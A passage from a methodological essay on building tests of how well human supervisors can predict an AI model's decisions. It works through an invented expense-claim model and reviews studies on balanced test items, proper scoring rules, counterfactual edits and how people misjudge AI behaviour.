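The model's mistakes make up a far larger share of a balanced test than of ordinary work. The expense model is wrong on about one claim in five, but it would be wrong on 10 of the 20 forward items. The table shows how this could change the ranking of two imaginary supervisors who both know the policy.

| Predictor | Accuracy when the model is right | Accuracy when the model is wrong | Balanced test | Ordinary claims |
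|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervisor A | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 82% |
| Supervisor B | 75% | 70% | 72.5% | 74% |
| Someone who always expects the right decision | 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

B scores higher on the balanced test, but A scores higher on ordinary claims. Out of 100 ordinary claims, B would predict 14 of the 20 mistakes but would also wrongly predict a mistake on 20 of the 80 good decisions. A would predict only 6 of the mistakes, with 4 false alarms. B is probably the better choice if a missed mistake is serious and a second look takes little effort.

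Neither overall percentage shows this, so the company should report accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong decisions. It can then estimate accuracy on ordinary claims by weighting the two figures by 80% and 20%, as in the last column. This works only if the company picked the items at random from the model's right and wrong decisions. If wrong approvals and wrong refusals aren't equally common among ordinary claims, the company also needs a separate weight for each. Both figures will be rough, because each is based on 10 items and one answer changes it by 10 percentage points.

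People who know that a test has equal numbers of mistakes and correct decisions can use that fact when they predict. Suppose the model gets 20 of every 100 ordinary claims wrong, and long notes appear in 60% of its mistakes and 20% of its correct decisions. Then 12 mistakes and 16 correct decisions have long notes, so a sensible supervisor would expect the model to be right about a claim with a long note. On a balanced test of 20 claims, 6 mistakes and 2 correct decisions have long notes, so a sensible supervisor who knew about the balance would expect a mistake. A supervisor who didn't know would lose marks for a judgment that is correct at work.

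Hase and Bansal used a screening test to check that participants understood the balancing. Telling everyone about it is fairer than rewarding those who guess, but a supervisor who knows the exact count and has already predicted ten mistakes could assume that the model got the rest right. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) avoided a fixed count, though their predictors were language models. They chose 20 inputs that the target system classified correctly and 20 that it got wrong, then split all 40 at random into 20 learning examples and 20 test items. The test then nearly always has between 7 and 13 mistakes, but nobody can work out the exact number from the design.

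The need to find enough mistakes can also distort the choice of items. In one experiment, Colin and colleagues used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes because the classifier confused the two often enough to fill half the test with errors. The expense company would need to check about 50 claims to find 10 mistakes. If either wrong approvals or wrong refusals are rare, it would need to check more to find 5 of each. Someone who knows the policy well would have to work out the right decision for every claim checked.

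Mills and colleagues avoided balancing by using questions with no objectively right answer, such as moral dilemmas, so people couldn't predict the model's answer just by knowing the subject. This approach wouldn't help the expense company, because its policy determines the right answer for most claims.

### Choices or probabilities

Having supervisors choose "approve" or "refuse" for each claim is quick and easy to understand, but it doesn't record how sure they are. This matters because confidence and accuracy can change by very different amounts. In a counterfactual task with 28 participants, Hong and Roth found that explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

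Alternatively, people can be asked for a probability, as in Carlini's game. In the expense test, they would estimate how likely the model is to refuse the claim.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If a supervisor gives a probability *q* that the model will refuse, the score is (*q* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it approves. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A supervisor who always says 50% scores 0.25.

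Take the €70 client dinner. One supervisor gives a 90% chance of refusal and another gives 60%.

| Stated chance of refusal | Score if the model refuses | Score if the model approves |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Both supervisors think refusal is more likely, so a forced choice would give them the same mark whatever the model did. If the model approves the claim, the Brier score penalizes the confident supervisor more than twice as heavily as the hesitant one.

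With a probability key, the company replaces *o* with the share of runs in which the model refused. If that share is 65%, the first supervisor scores (0.90 − 0.65)² = 0.0625 and the second scores (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025. The second supervisor does better because their forecast of 60% was only five points from the measured refusal rate.

Supervisors can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the model refuses with probability *p* and the supervisor predicts *q*, the expected score against a single run is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first part is the supervisor's error and is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The second part comes from the model's randomness, so no supervisor can reduce it, but scoring against a probability key removes it. For the perfect overseer on the mix of 95% and 65% items, the first part is 0 and the second averages 0.1375.

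Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities in this way are called *proper*. The absolute difference between *q* and *o* isn't proper. Someone who believes a refusal has a 65% chance expects a penalty of 0.455 for answering 65% but only 0.35 for answering 100%.

The log loss in Carlini's game is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. On one player's results page, three of the 28 answers have a loss of 6.908, which means the player gave a probability of about 0.1% to what happened. Those three answers account for 60% of the player's total loss. On a 20-item test, one such answer could outweigh almost everything a supervisor showed they knew on the other items. The Brier score for an item can't exceed 1, so it seems the better choice for a short test.

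Stated probabilities also have a drawback, because people who are overconfident about everything will get worse Brier scores even if they know the model well. To separate overconfidence from knowledge of the model, the company can ask supervisors to choose a decision first and then say how likely they are to be right, from 50% to 100%. This gives the company a percentage of correct choices as well as a Brier score, and nobody can skip an item.

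### Piloting the items

Before using the test, the company should try it on a few people who resemble the supervisors but won't take the real test. It can ask them to explain their answers aloud. Some will probably say what the policy requires rather than what the model will do, which means the instructions need revising. Others may find clues that the company missed, such as the words "resubmitted after refusal" in an employee's note.

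Time was also limited in the pilot, so Hase and Bansal gave some participants 16 items instead of 32. They excluded two people who did badly on the screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. A company assessing its own supervisors can't discard people so easily. If someone misunderstands the task, the company should explain it again and give them a few practice claims before the scored items begin.

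## Writing items about changed inputs

The other 20 items in the blueprint are counterfactual, such as the question of what the model would have decided if the €70 client dinner had cost €45.

These items take more work than forward items because each needs two inputs. The company picks a starter claim, decides what to change and by how much, and checks that the changed claim makes sense. It then runs the model on both versions and selects items so that the model's decision changes in a suitable share of them. The starter claims can come from the same random draw as the forward items, but no claim should appear in both halves of the test, because a counterfactual item reveals the model's decision on its starter.

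### How much to change

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help other models predict its behavior. They argue that the quality of the result depends on how well the changed inputs are chosen, and that earlier studies often chose them badly.

Many earlier studies changed only one thing at a time, which is too small a change to show whether a predictor knows how two things combine. Suppose the expense model approves a €45 dinner with no clients. If the price rises to €70, the model refuses. If the employee instead adds a note that two clients came, the model still approves. Anyone who knows the €50 limit would predict both results. If both things change, the model refuses the dinner even though the policy allows it. Only this last item distinguishes a supervisor who knows that the model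 overlooks notes from one who assumes that it follows the policy.

Other changes produce inputs that make no sense. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that edits one concept at a time, and it produced a company executive earning less than $3,000 a month and a cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A supervisor may get such an item wrong and still know well how the model treats real cases.

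A change can also be so large that the item tests what the system knows about the world. Chen and colleagues gave an example in the instructions they wrote for generating questions. An AI says that a bee hummingbird couldn't balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The changed question asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The reasoning is the same, since both questions call for comparing two weights. But nobody can predict the answer without knowing what weight the AI would give for a dollar bill, and nothing in its first answer reveals that. (A real one weighs about 1 gram.)

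Chen and colleagues knew about this problem and told annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes about every object would take too long. In a test of overseers, the system's false beliefs are part of what there is to know, so the dollar bill can still be used. It belongs in a forward item, because a starter only distracts when the answer depends mainly on something missing from it.

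To avoid all three faults, Mayne and colleagues paired existing cases instead of writing changed ones. They took datasets such as records of heart patients and bank customers, sorted numbers such as age into bands, and removed duplicates. They then paired each case with its neighbors, meaning cases that differed from it in at most two features. They skipped any case with too few neighbors and made sure that each group of neighbors included both outcomes, such as patients with and without heart disease.

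Pairs like these are mostly believable because both cases come from the data, although one of the seven datasets was synthetic and another consisted of computer-generated moral dilemmas. The limit of two features also seems sensible, because explanations helped LLM predictors less when Mayne and colleagues let more features differ. This fits the idea that a system's behavior in distant cases depends on things the explanation doesn't mention.

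The expense company could easily search its old claims for pairs that differ in amount, receipt or date. Employees' notes are harder because there is no obvious way to count the differences between two pieces of text. Someone will have to edit the notes by hand and ask a colleague whether the result looks like a real claim. Old claims also can't supply combinations of features that have never come up, though a supervisor may one day have to deal with one.

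### Recording whether the answer changed

Suppose the model refuses a claim in 65% of runs. If the company runs that claim twice without changing anything, the two decisions will differ 45.5% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). With only one run of each version, the decisions could therefore differ even if the change had no effect, so both versions need repeated runs.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) introduces a procedure for this that also works when the output is free text. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain animation code that contained a function, randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently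 caused the mistake.

A second language model counted the mistakes by answering one yes-or-no question about each response. Karvonen and colleagues fixed that question before trying any edits, so nobody could redefine the mistake after seeing the results. They counted an edit as changing the behavior if the mistake's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 or less. They discarded everything in between.

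The wide gap between the cutoffs makes sense because, with 30 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference can reach about 13 points. A movement of 15 points could easily be noise, while a movement of 50 almost certainly isn't. The expense company could apply the same cutoffs to the model's refusal rate. But the cutoffs exclude some real effects. An edit that completely removes a behavior found in 30% of responses moves the rate by only 30 points, so it can't count as a change.

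Karvonen and colleagues used language models as predictors and gave them a description of each edit. The model that wrote the descriptions wasn't shown the outcome, so its wording couldn't hint at it. Items written for human predictors need the same protection. "The employee finally attached the receipt" suggests an approval, while "the employee attached a receipt" doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues also had an AI agent try to reproduce each result from the description of the edit, and about 90% of the items passed this check.

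Karvonen and colleagues rejected edits that altered several things at once because they were investigating what causes a behavior, and such edits leave the cause unclear. Mayne and colleagues had a different aim and wanted edits that changed more than one feature. A prediction test requires only the model's decision, so the expense company can use both kinds of edit, provided that supervisors can see everything that changed.

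Free text is also hard to test because a person could understand a system well and still not guess its exact words. One solution is to ask a fixed yes-or-no question about the text. Chen and colleagues suggest another, showing people the real output among invented ones and asking them to pick it out. The model's explanation won't help anyone choose unless the invented outputs conflict with it. For example, if the explanation is that the model includes named people and places in its summaries, the invented summaries should leave names out.

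*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped users predict changes in the summaries, but left much room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that counterfactual prediction suits tasks that need skill better than tasks that need knowledge. A medical suggestion can depend on facts that no explanation of a different case would mention, and the dollar bill example may show the same problem on a small scale.

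### Choosing the share of flips

How often a change alters the answer depends heavily on the change. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) inserted cues into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors one of the answers. One set of six cues changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time, and another set of six changed them 16% of the time. If the answer changes in only 16% of a test's items, someone who always predicts no change will score 84%.

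Karvonen and colleagues made half of their items changes and half non-changes, and the expense company should probably do the same. It should also balance the items by whether the model is right about the changed claim, as it did for the forward items.

| Decision on the changed claim | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Differs from the starter decision | 5 | 5 |
| Same as the starter decision | 5 | 5 |

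The company could write three of these from the €70 client dinner. If the price falls to €45, the model approves the dinner, which is a correct flip. If the price rises to €90, the model still refuses, which is correct because the limit with clients is €80. At €60, the model also refuses, which is incorrect. For an incorrect flip, the company could start from the approved €45 dinner without clients and change both the price and the guests. In the balanced test, a supervisor who always repeats the starter decision gets 10 out of 20, and so does one who knows the policy and assumes that the model follows it.

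Filling the table may take many attempts. If only 16% of changes flip the decision, the company would need to try about 63 changes to find 10 flips, and more to find 5 that are also mistakes.

The items without a flip need as much thought as the others. If they all changed the name of the restaurant, supervisors would soon learn to recognize them. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by taking these items from failed experiments, in which the investigating model had wrongly predicted that the edit would matter. The company could use changes that an experienced colleague wrongly thought would alter the decision.

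Hase and Potts made their items hard in another way, by generating new questions related to the starters and keeping only those on which the target system and the predictor disagreed about the right answer. Predictors couldn't succeed by answering the questions themselves. But each question had two options, so a predictor that always reversed its own answer would have been right every time. The balanced table doesn't have this weakness, because the model is right about half of the changed claims.

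With forward items, the company could reweight the results to estimate accuracy on ordinary claims. It can't easily do this for written changes because no file of ordinary changes exists. It should instead report accuracy on flips and on unchanged decisions separately. Pairs of real claims are an exception, because the company can count how often the model's decisions differ across all such pairs in its files and weight the results accordingly.

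### When people predict from an explanation

Chen and colleagues tested the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both current in 2023, in four steps.

The model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer. A language model then read the explanation and wrote ten follow-up questions that the explanation seemed likely to settle. People predicted from the explanation how the model would answer each one. The researchers then asked the model the follow-up questions and compared its answers with the predictions.

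The third step was difficult because annotators disagreed about which other questions an explanation applies to. One model answered that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human, since monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this explanation revealed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model evidently compares lifespans. Others pointed out that the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks.

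This is why Chen and colleagues treated prediction as logical entailment and had annotators consider only what follows from the explanation and common knowledge. For example, the explanation "All birds can fly" implies that the model will say penguins can fly, even though they can't. They excluded questions on which the explanation implied nothing. Even under this rule, annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50.

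*Simulation precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matched the one inferred from its explanation. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives four of them, precision is 4/6, or 67%. *Simulation generality* measures how varied those questions are, and is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions. Chen and colleagues tried three similarity measures. One divides the number of content words two questions share by the total number of distinct content words across the two. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three content words (hard, find, Casablanca) out of six, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that applied only to these two questions would have a generality of 0.5.

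Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Whether the model explained itself before or after answering made little difference. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and made the models argue for the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. For each question they compared four explanations, two from each model. More plausible explanations were no better for prediction, with a correlation of 0.012 or 0.021 depending on the method. Two people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of nearly 0.4, so the ratings weren't pure noise.

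The true correlation might be somewhat higher, because random error in the precision estimates pulls the measured correlation toward zero. Only about six in ten follow-up questions were predictable, so each explanation's precision was estimated from roughly six answers. At a true precision of 80%, the standard error is about 16 points. Still, nothing in these results suggests that an overseer can tell which explanations to rely on by how convincing they sound.

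The entailment rule is wrong for a test of overseers because it forbids them from using their knowledge that a model doesn't always stick to its stated reasons. A supervisor who knew this about GPT-4 might have correctly predicted its answer about pork belly. The expense company should ask supervisors what the model will decide and require an answer every time.

### How the type of change affects difficulty

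Hong and Roth's study with 28 student volunteers is the clearest evidence that the way researchers build an item determines how hard it is. Most of the volunteers used language models often. Hong and Roth took 50 starter questions that GPT-4 had answered and changed each one in seven ways to make 350 follow-up questions.

Language models wrote three of the seven sets. They received the starter question and GPT-4's yes-or-no answer, and had to write a follow-up question whose answer they could confidently guess. The other four sets follow ideas from the philosopher Paul Grice about what makes communication cooperative, such as saying neither too much nor too little. The table shows how often participants predicted GPT-4's answer correctly and the flip rate Hong and Roth measured on a larger set of questions.

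| Type of change | Example or source | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Flip rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Presupposition flip | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan *if the sea were 4,000 meters higher*? | 36% | 40% | 53% |
| Free rewriting | GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 53% |
| Free rewriting | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Free rewriting | Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 58% | 52% |
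| Contextualization | Adds one or two relevant facts to the question | 76% | 82% | 35% |
| Lexical substitution | "A car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% | 40% |
| Scalar adjustment | "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% | 40% |
| All types | | 61.4% | 63.4% | |

Unaided accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% across the types of change, even though the starter questions, the target system and the pool of participants were the same for every type. Each type had only 50 follow-up questions, so a difference of a few points means little, but the 46-point gap is far too large to be luck. If the expense company writes a second version of its test, it should keep the same content areas and the same number of each type of change.

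Flip rates probably explain part of the difference. The three easiest types had the lowest rates, so repeating the starter answer works better on them. But that strategy would get only about 60% to 65% of those questions right, and participants did better. General knowledge must have helped too. People can expect a yes to "Do some birds fly?" without knowing anything about GPT-4, so such questions are easy but uninformative.

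Participants did worse than chance at predicting answers to presupposition flips. Hong and Roth had told GPT-4 to write these questions so that the answer would reverse, but the models' answers changed only about half the time. Participants may often have based their predictions on the new condition when GPT-4's answers didn't reflect it. Item writers therefore have good reason never to use the intended answer as the key. Similarly, a language model had judged each free rewrite easy to guess, but people did little better than chance on them.

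Participants always saw the explanations second, on questions they had already answered, so the explanations may not have caused the small rise in overall accuracy or the much larger rise in confidence. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, practice could explain some of the improvement, and seeing the questions again could also have made people more confident. Fatigue could have had the opposite effect.

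Hong and Roth could have separated these effects by showing each person half of the questions with explanations and half without, then swapping the halves for the next person. Everyone would have seen each question once, and practice would have affected both conditions equally. A group that saw every question twice without explanations would also have shown how much answers improve on a second look.

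### What people's reasons reveal

Participants also wrote a sentence or two about how they made each prediction. Hong and Roth describe four patterns in these explanations. They chose the examples to illustrate their numerical results and didn't count how often each pattern occurred, so the patterns are more useful as ideas for writing items than as findings about people in general.

Explanations helped when they included a rule that the model also applied to the new question. One explanation included the fact that the National School Lunch Program gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students. A participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a question about whether few American students are guaranteed lunch at school.

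When the new question was almost the same as the starter, people usually predicted correctly before seeing the explanation because they expected the same answer. Explanations can do little to improve predictions on such items. One participant noted that an explanation about the National Zoo's lack of harbor seals only supported their first guess.

When the new question changed an important condition, the explanation often didn't cover the change. One participant had to predict whether GPT-4 would still say that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. The participant quoted the phrase "if all conditions align" from the explanation, but the conditions had changed, and the participant couldn't tell how that would affect GPT-4's answer.

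In the most worrying pattern, an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison was persuasive, but it didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

In the expense company's pilot, reasons like these can show whether people who get an item wrong misread the change or expected the model to behave differently. The company should rewrite an item that people misread, but an item is probably worth keeping if people understood the change and the model's decision still surprised them.

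## Scores that can be reached without knowing the system

A supervisor who has never seen the expense model's decisions can still predict most of them by reading the policy, because the model usually follows it. The *floor* of a test is the best score someone can expect from a strategy that uses no knowledge of the target system. A score of 75% is impressive if the floor is 50%, but if the floor is 80%, the supervisor would have done better by relying on the policy alone.

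### Five strategies and what they score

The company should check its test against at least five strategies.

The simplest way to score points without knowing the system is to guess. With *k* equally plausible options, a guesser expects to get 1/*k* of the items right, which is 50% for approve-or-refuse items. How easy an item is to guess depends as much on its format as on its content. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates test questions for "unguessability", from 0 for a question that gives the answer away to 100 for a good open-ended question.

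Someone can also predict that the system will give the right answer every time. Their score will equal the system's accuracy, which is 80% on ordinary claims, and will rise as systems improve. If the company switched to a model that was right 98% of the time, a supervisor who knew nothing about it could score 98%.

Few people always know the right answer, so they use their own answer as the prediction, and it is sometimes wrong. If a supervisor decides 90% of claims correctly, the model decides 80% correctly, and their errors are independent, their answers will match on 74% of claims. Both are right on 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2). Two wrong answers always match here because there are only two possible decisions. On a question with four options, the supervisor and the model could choose different wrong answers, so the strategy would score lower.

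On counterfactual items, people who always repeat the starter answer score one minus the share of changes that flip the decision. If 30% of the changes flip it, they score 70%. Always reversing the starter answer would score only 30% in that case, but it beats repeating when more than half of the changes flip the decision.

Finally, someone can predict the system's most common answer every time. If the model approves 70% of expense claims, always predicting approval scores 70%. Someone who knows nothing about the system would still find this strategy if they expected most expense claims to be approved.

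The table gives the expected scores, using those invented approval and flip rates.

| Strategy | What it scores | Unbalanced items | Fully balanced items |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Guessing | One divided by the number of options | 50% | 50% |
| Naming the right answer | The system's accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Giving one's own answer | How often the person and the system agree | 74% | 50% if errors are independent |
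| Repeating the starter answer | One minus the share of flips | 70% | 50% |
| Naming the most common answer | That answer's share of the items | 70% | 50% |

Balancing the items so that the model is right on half of them fixes the problem in the second and third rows. The supervisor who is right 90% of the time now scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50%, as would one who is right 60% of the time.

It doesn't fix the last two rows, which must each be balanced separately. The company's plan for the counterfactual half had 20 items, five for each combination of flip or no flip and right or wrong decision, but it didn't limit how many changed claims the model approves. If the model refused 13 of the 20, always predicting refusal would score 65%. To prevent this, flips, correct decisions and approvals each make up half the items in the plan below, and approvals are also split evenly between flips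 and non-flips and between right and wrong decisions.

| | Right to approve | Right to refuse | Wrong to approve | Wrong to refuse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision flips | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision stays the same | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

### Why balancing can fail

The 50% score for giving one's own answer assumes that a person's errors are independent of the model's, but often they aren't. For example, a claim with a confusing note may mislead both. Suppose a supervisor wrongly decides 5% of the claims that the model gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong. The supervisor's answers match the model's on 95% of the first group and on 25% of the second, where they match only if the supervisor makes the same mistake. If the two groups are the same size, the supervisor scores (95% + 25%) / 2 = 60% by giving their own answers.

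In general, this strategy scores 50% plus half the difference between the two error rates. A supervisor who never made a mistake would score exactly 50%, so the weaker supervisor scores ten points more by sharing the model's confusions. The effect also occurs on ordinary claims, but it is small. This supervisor's answers would match the model's on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81% of those claims, one point more than if the supervisor always gave the right answer.

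Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found shared errors of this kind in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, a pot of soup is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The soup gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, but both people and models often chose "warmer". Someone who made this mistake and assumed a model would answer the same way would often predict the model correctly, and would appear to understand its weakness.

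Across scenario types, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly Gemma-4-12b, the model that fitted them best, preferred the right answer. The correlation was weaker among individual scenarios of the same type. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same scenario again, so the mistakes weren't just lapses of attention.

Stronger models shared fewer of these patterns. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less than some weaker models' did. The extra points for giving one's own answer may therefore shrink as models improve, but the company can't assume they will, because the overlap varies a lot between tasks. *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of language task and language. For mathematics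 problems, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between how hard people rate a problem and how often models get it wrong. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of grading children's short written answers, models didn't reliably do worse on the answers that human graders disagreed about.

The company can easily measure the overlap for its own claims by asking the people in its pilot to decide each claim themselves, then counting how often their decisions match the model's. If they match on 60% of a balanced test, the floor is 60%.

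### People expect an AI to choose as they would

On questions with no right answer, such as the moral dilemmas in ALMANACS, people can still give their own answer as their prediction of the AI's. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested how much people's predictions about an AI depend on their own preferences.

In January 2025, 300 people in the United States, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, first made nine economic decisions for real money. They decided how much to wager on a gamble, how much extra money they would need to wait another 30 days for a payment, and how much to give to a stranger. They also chose whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

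Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot had chosen on average when asked to decide for a human user. They made ten predictions, one of them about a problem they hadn't faced themselves. They saw the exact instructions given to the chatbot but weren't told that it was GPT-4o. Each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average earned a ten-cent bonus, and participants received no feedback during the task.

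The table shows four of the problems. Relative accuracy is 0 if the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 if it equals the average GPT-4o choice.

| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice | Relative accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 |
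| Tokens wagered, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |

He and colleagues calculated relative accuracy by dividing the prediction's distance from the human average by the sum of its distances from the human average and the GPT-4o average. In the first row, the unrounded distances are 4.4 and 17.3, so relative accuracy is 4.4 / 21.7 = 0.20. Across the nine problems, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so predictions were always much closer to the human average than to the GPT-4o average.

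Even these low figures can overstate participants' accuracy, because the measure ignores direction. In the wagering problem, GPT-4o was far more cautious than people, but participants expected it to be slightly less cautious. Their prediction was therefore further from GPT-4o's choice than their own average choice was, but it still scored 0.15.

Individuals also projected their own preferences onto the chatbot. For each problem, He and colleagues estimated how much higher people's predictions were, on average, for each unit increase in their own choice. These slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The slope for the first problem in the table was 0.35, so someone who gave away 20 tokens more than another participant predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give away 7 more.

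Participants predicted how many of 200 tokens the chatbot would give away in the one problem they hadn't faced themselves. People who had been generous in the other giving problems predicted a more generous chatbot, which makes it less likely that they were just repeating their own choices from memory. Their choices in each of those other problems explained between 11% and 18% of the variation in predictions, while their wagers explained 4% at most.

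People who used generative AI at least two days a week, paid for a subscription or had used the model in question were no more accurate than other participants. Companies that plan to choose overseers by how much they use AI may therefore be using a poor criterion. But the study didn't test whether it helps to watch one system make the same kind of decision every day, which is different from using chatbots in general.

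The 33 people whom the software detected copying text had errors about 15% smaller. He and colleagues suspect that some of them asked a language model. A company should therefore supervise its test, or at least control which tools people can use.

In September 2025, He and colleagues ran the study again with 300 new people, who predicted other participants' average choices instead of the chatbot's. These predictions were much more accurate. People gave away 20 of 100 tokens and predicted 24, an error of 4 tokens, compared with 17 for predictions about GPT-4o. Yet the new group projected their own choices onto other people about as strongly as the first group had projected theirs onto the chatbot.

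The second group may not have had special insight into other people. Someone predicting other people's choices will be roughly right on average if they assume that others choose as they do. The two groups also differed in age and background, so He and colleagues place little weight on the difference in accuracy.

The same problem arises when comparing AI systems. The first group's predictions generally fitted two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash, better than GPT-4o. If He and colleagues had scored those predictions against a smaller model, the participants would have seemed to understand AI better without knowing more about it. GPT-4o is now old, and people's predictions may fit newer systems better or worse. The tendency to project is more likely to last, since it doesn't depend on what the system chooses.

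### Generalizing from one answer to another

Overseers usually see some of a system's answers and have to judge what it will do next. Vafa and colleagues studied this judgment in 2024 by recording how people revised their estimate of a model's chances of answering one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections of tests for language models.

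For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy tells most people nothing about its arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore collected their 18,972 judgments in stages, and after each stage they trained a small language model to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. The trained model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

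These revisions often misled people. In one case, Llama-2-70B correctly worked out who was playing in which position after several football players swapped places. This made people more confident that it would answer a very similar question correctly, but it got that one wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a language model correctly defines a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably identify it in texts. The paper warns that people expect the two abilities to go together because they do in humans.

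Vafa and colleagues also compared how people generalize about other people and about models, using chemistry questions and logic puzzles, with human answers from 15 people. When participants were confident that a person would answer correctly, they were usually right, and their accuracy rose with their confidence. The relationship was much less clear for language models. Participants didn't know which answers came from people and which from models, so their beliefs about AI can't explain the difference. The result suggests that people's abilities fit human expectations better than models' abilities do, though two subjects and 15 people are too few to establish this.

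In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) independently tested a similar idea with 414 school mathematics questions. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of them right and people got 67%. Questions that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT, which got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expected otherwise. They paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. For each ten-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for people, participants' estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, although in these data neither kind of failure was a better predictor of its performance elsewhere.

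This supports Vafa and colleagues' main finding that people judge language models by patterns that hold for people, though it isn't an exact replication of their study. It also adds a sixth strategy to the list, which is to expect the system to fail wherever a person would struggle. That strategy would have gained nothing on ChatGPT's answers to these questions, but it could gain a lot on another system. Suppose a test has 20 claims, 10 that the model gets right and 10 that it gets wrong, and supervisors can see the correct decision on each. If they find 6 of the claims it gets wrong difficult, but only 2 of the claims it gets right, they would score 14 out of 20 by predicting a mistake on every difficult claim and a correct decision on the rest.

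How researchers describe the system can affect how much people do this. In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had two groups of about 60 people repeatedly assign questions to either an AI or a human. The AI did worse than humans on easy questions and better on hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like style, 34% of people ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". The expense test should therefore refer to "the model" and not give it a name or a personality.

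### Comparing the remedies

One way to correct for differences in task skill is to show everyone the correct answer. In the expense test, participants would read "The policy allows this claim" and say what they think the model decided. They could then no longer lose marks by misreading the policy or gain marks by making the same mistakes as the model.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses this method to test whether language models can predict their own behavior. In one item, a straight man spends a long time trying on clothes while a gay man stands and watches, and the question is which of them wasn't interested in fashion. The model is given the correct answer, the gay man, and asked how likely it is to choose it. It had answered "not enough information" in all five earlier attempts. To predict this, the predictor has to know that the model avoids a conclusion about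 a gay man even when the text supports it, because solving the question doesn't help.

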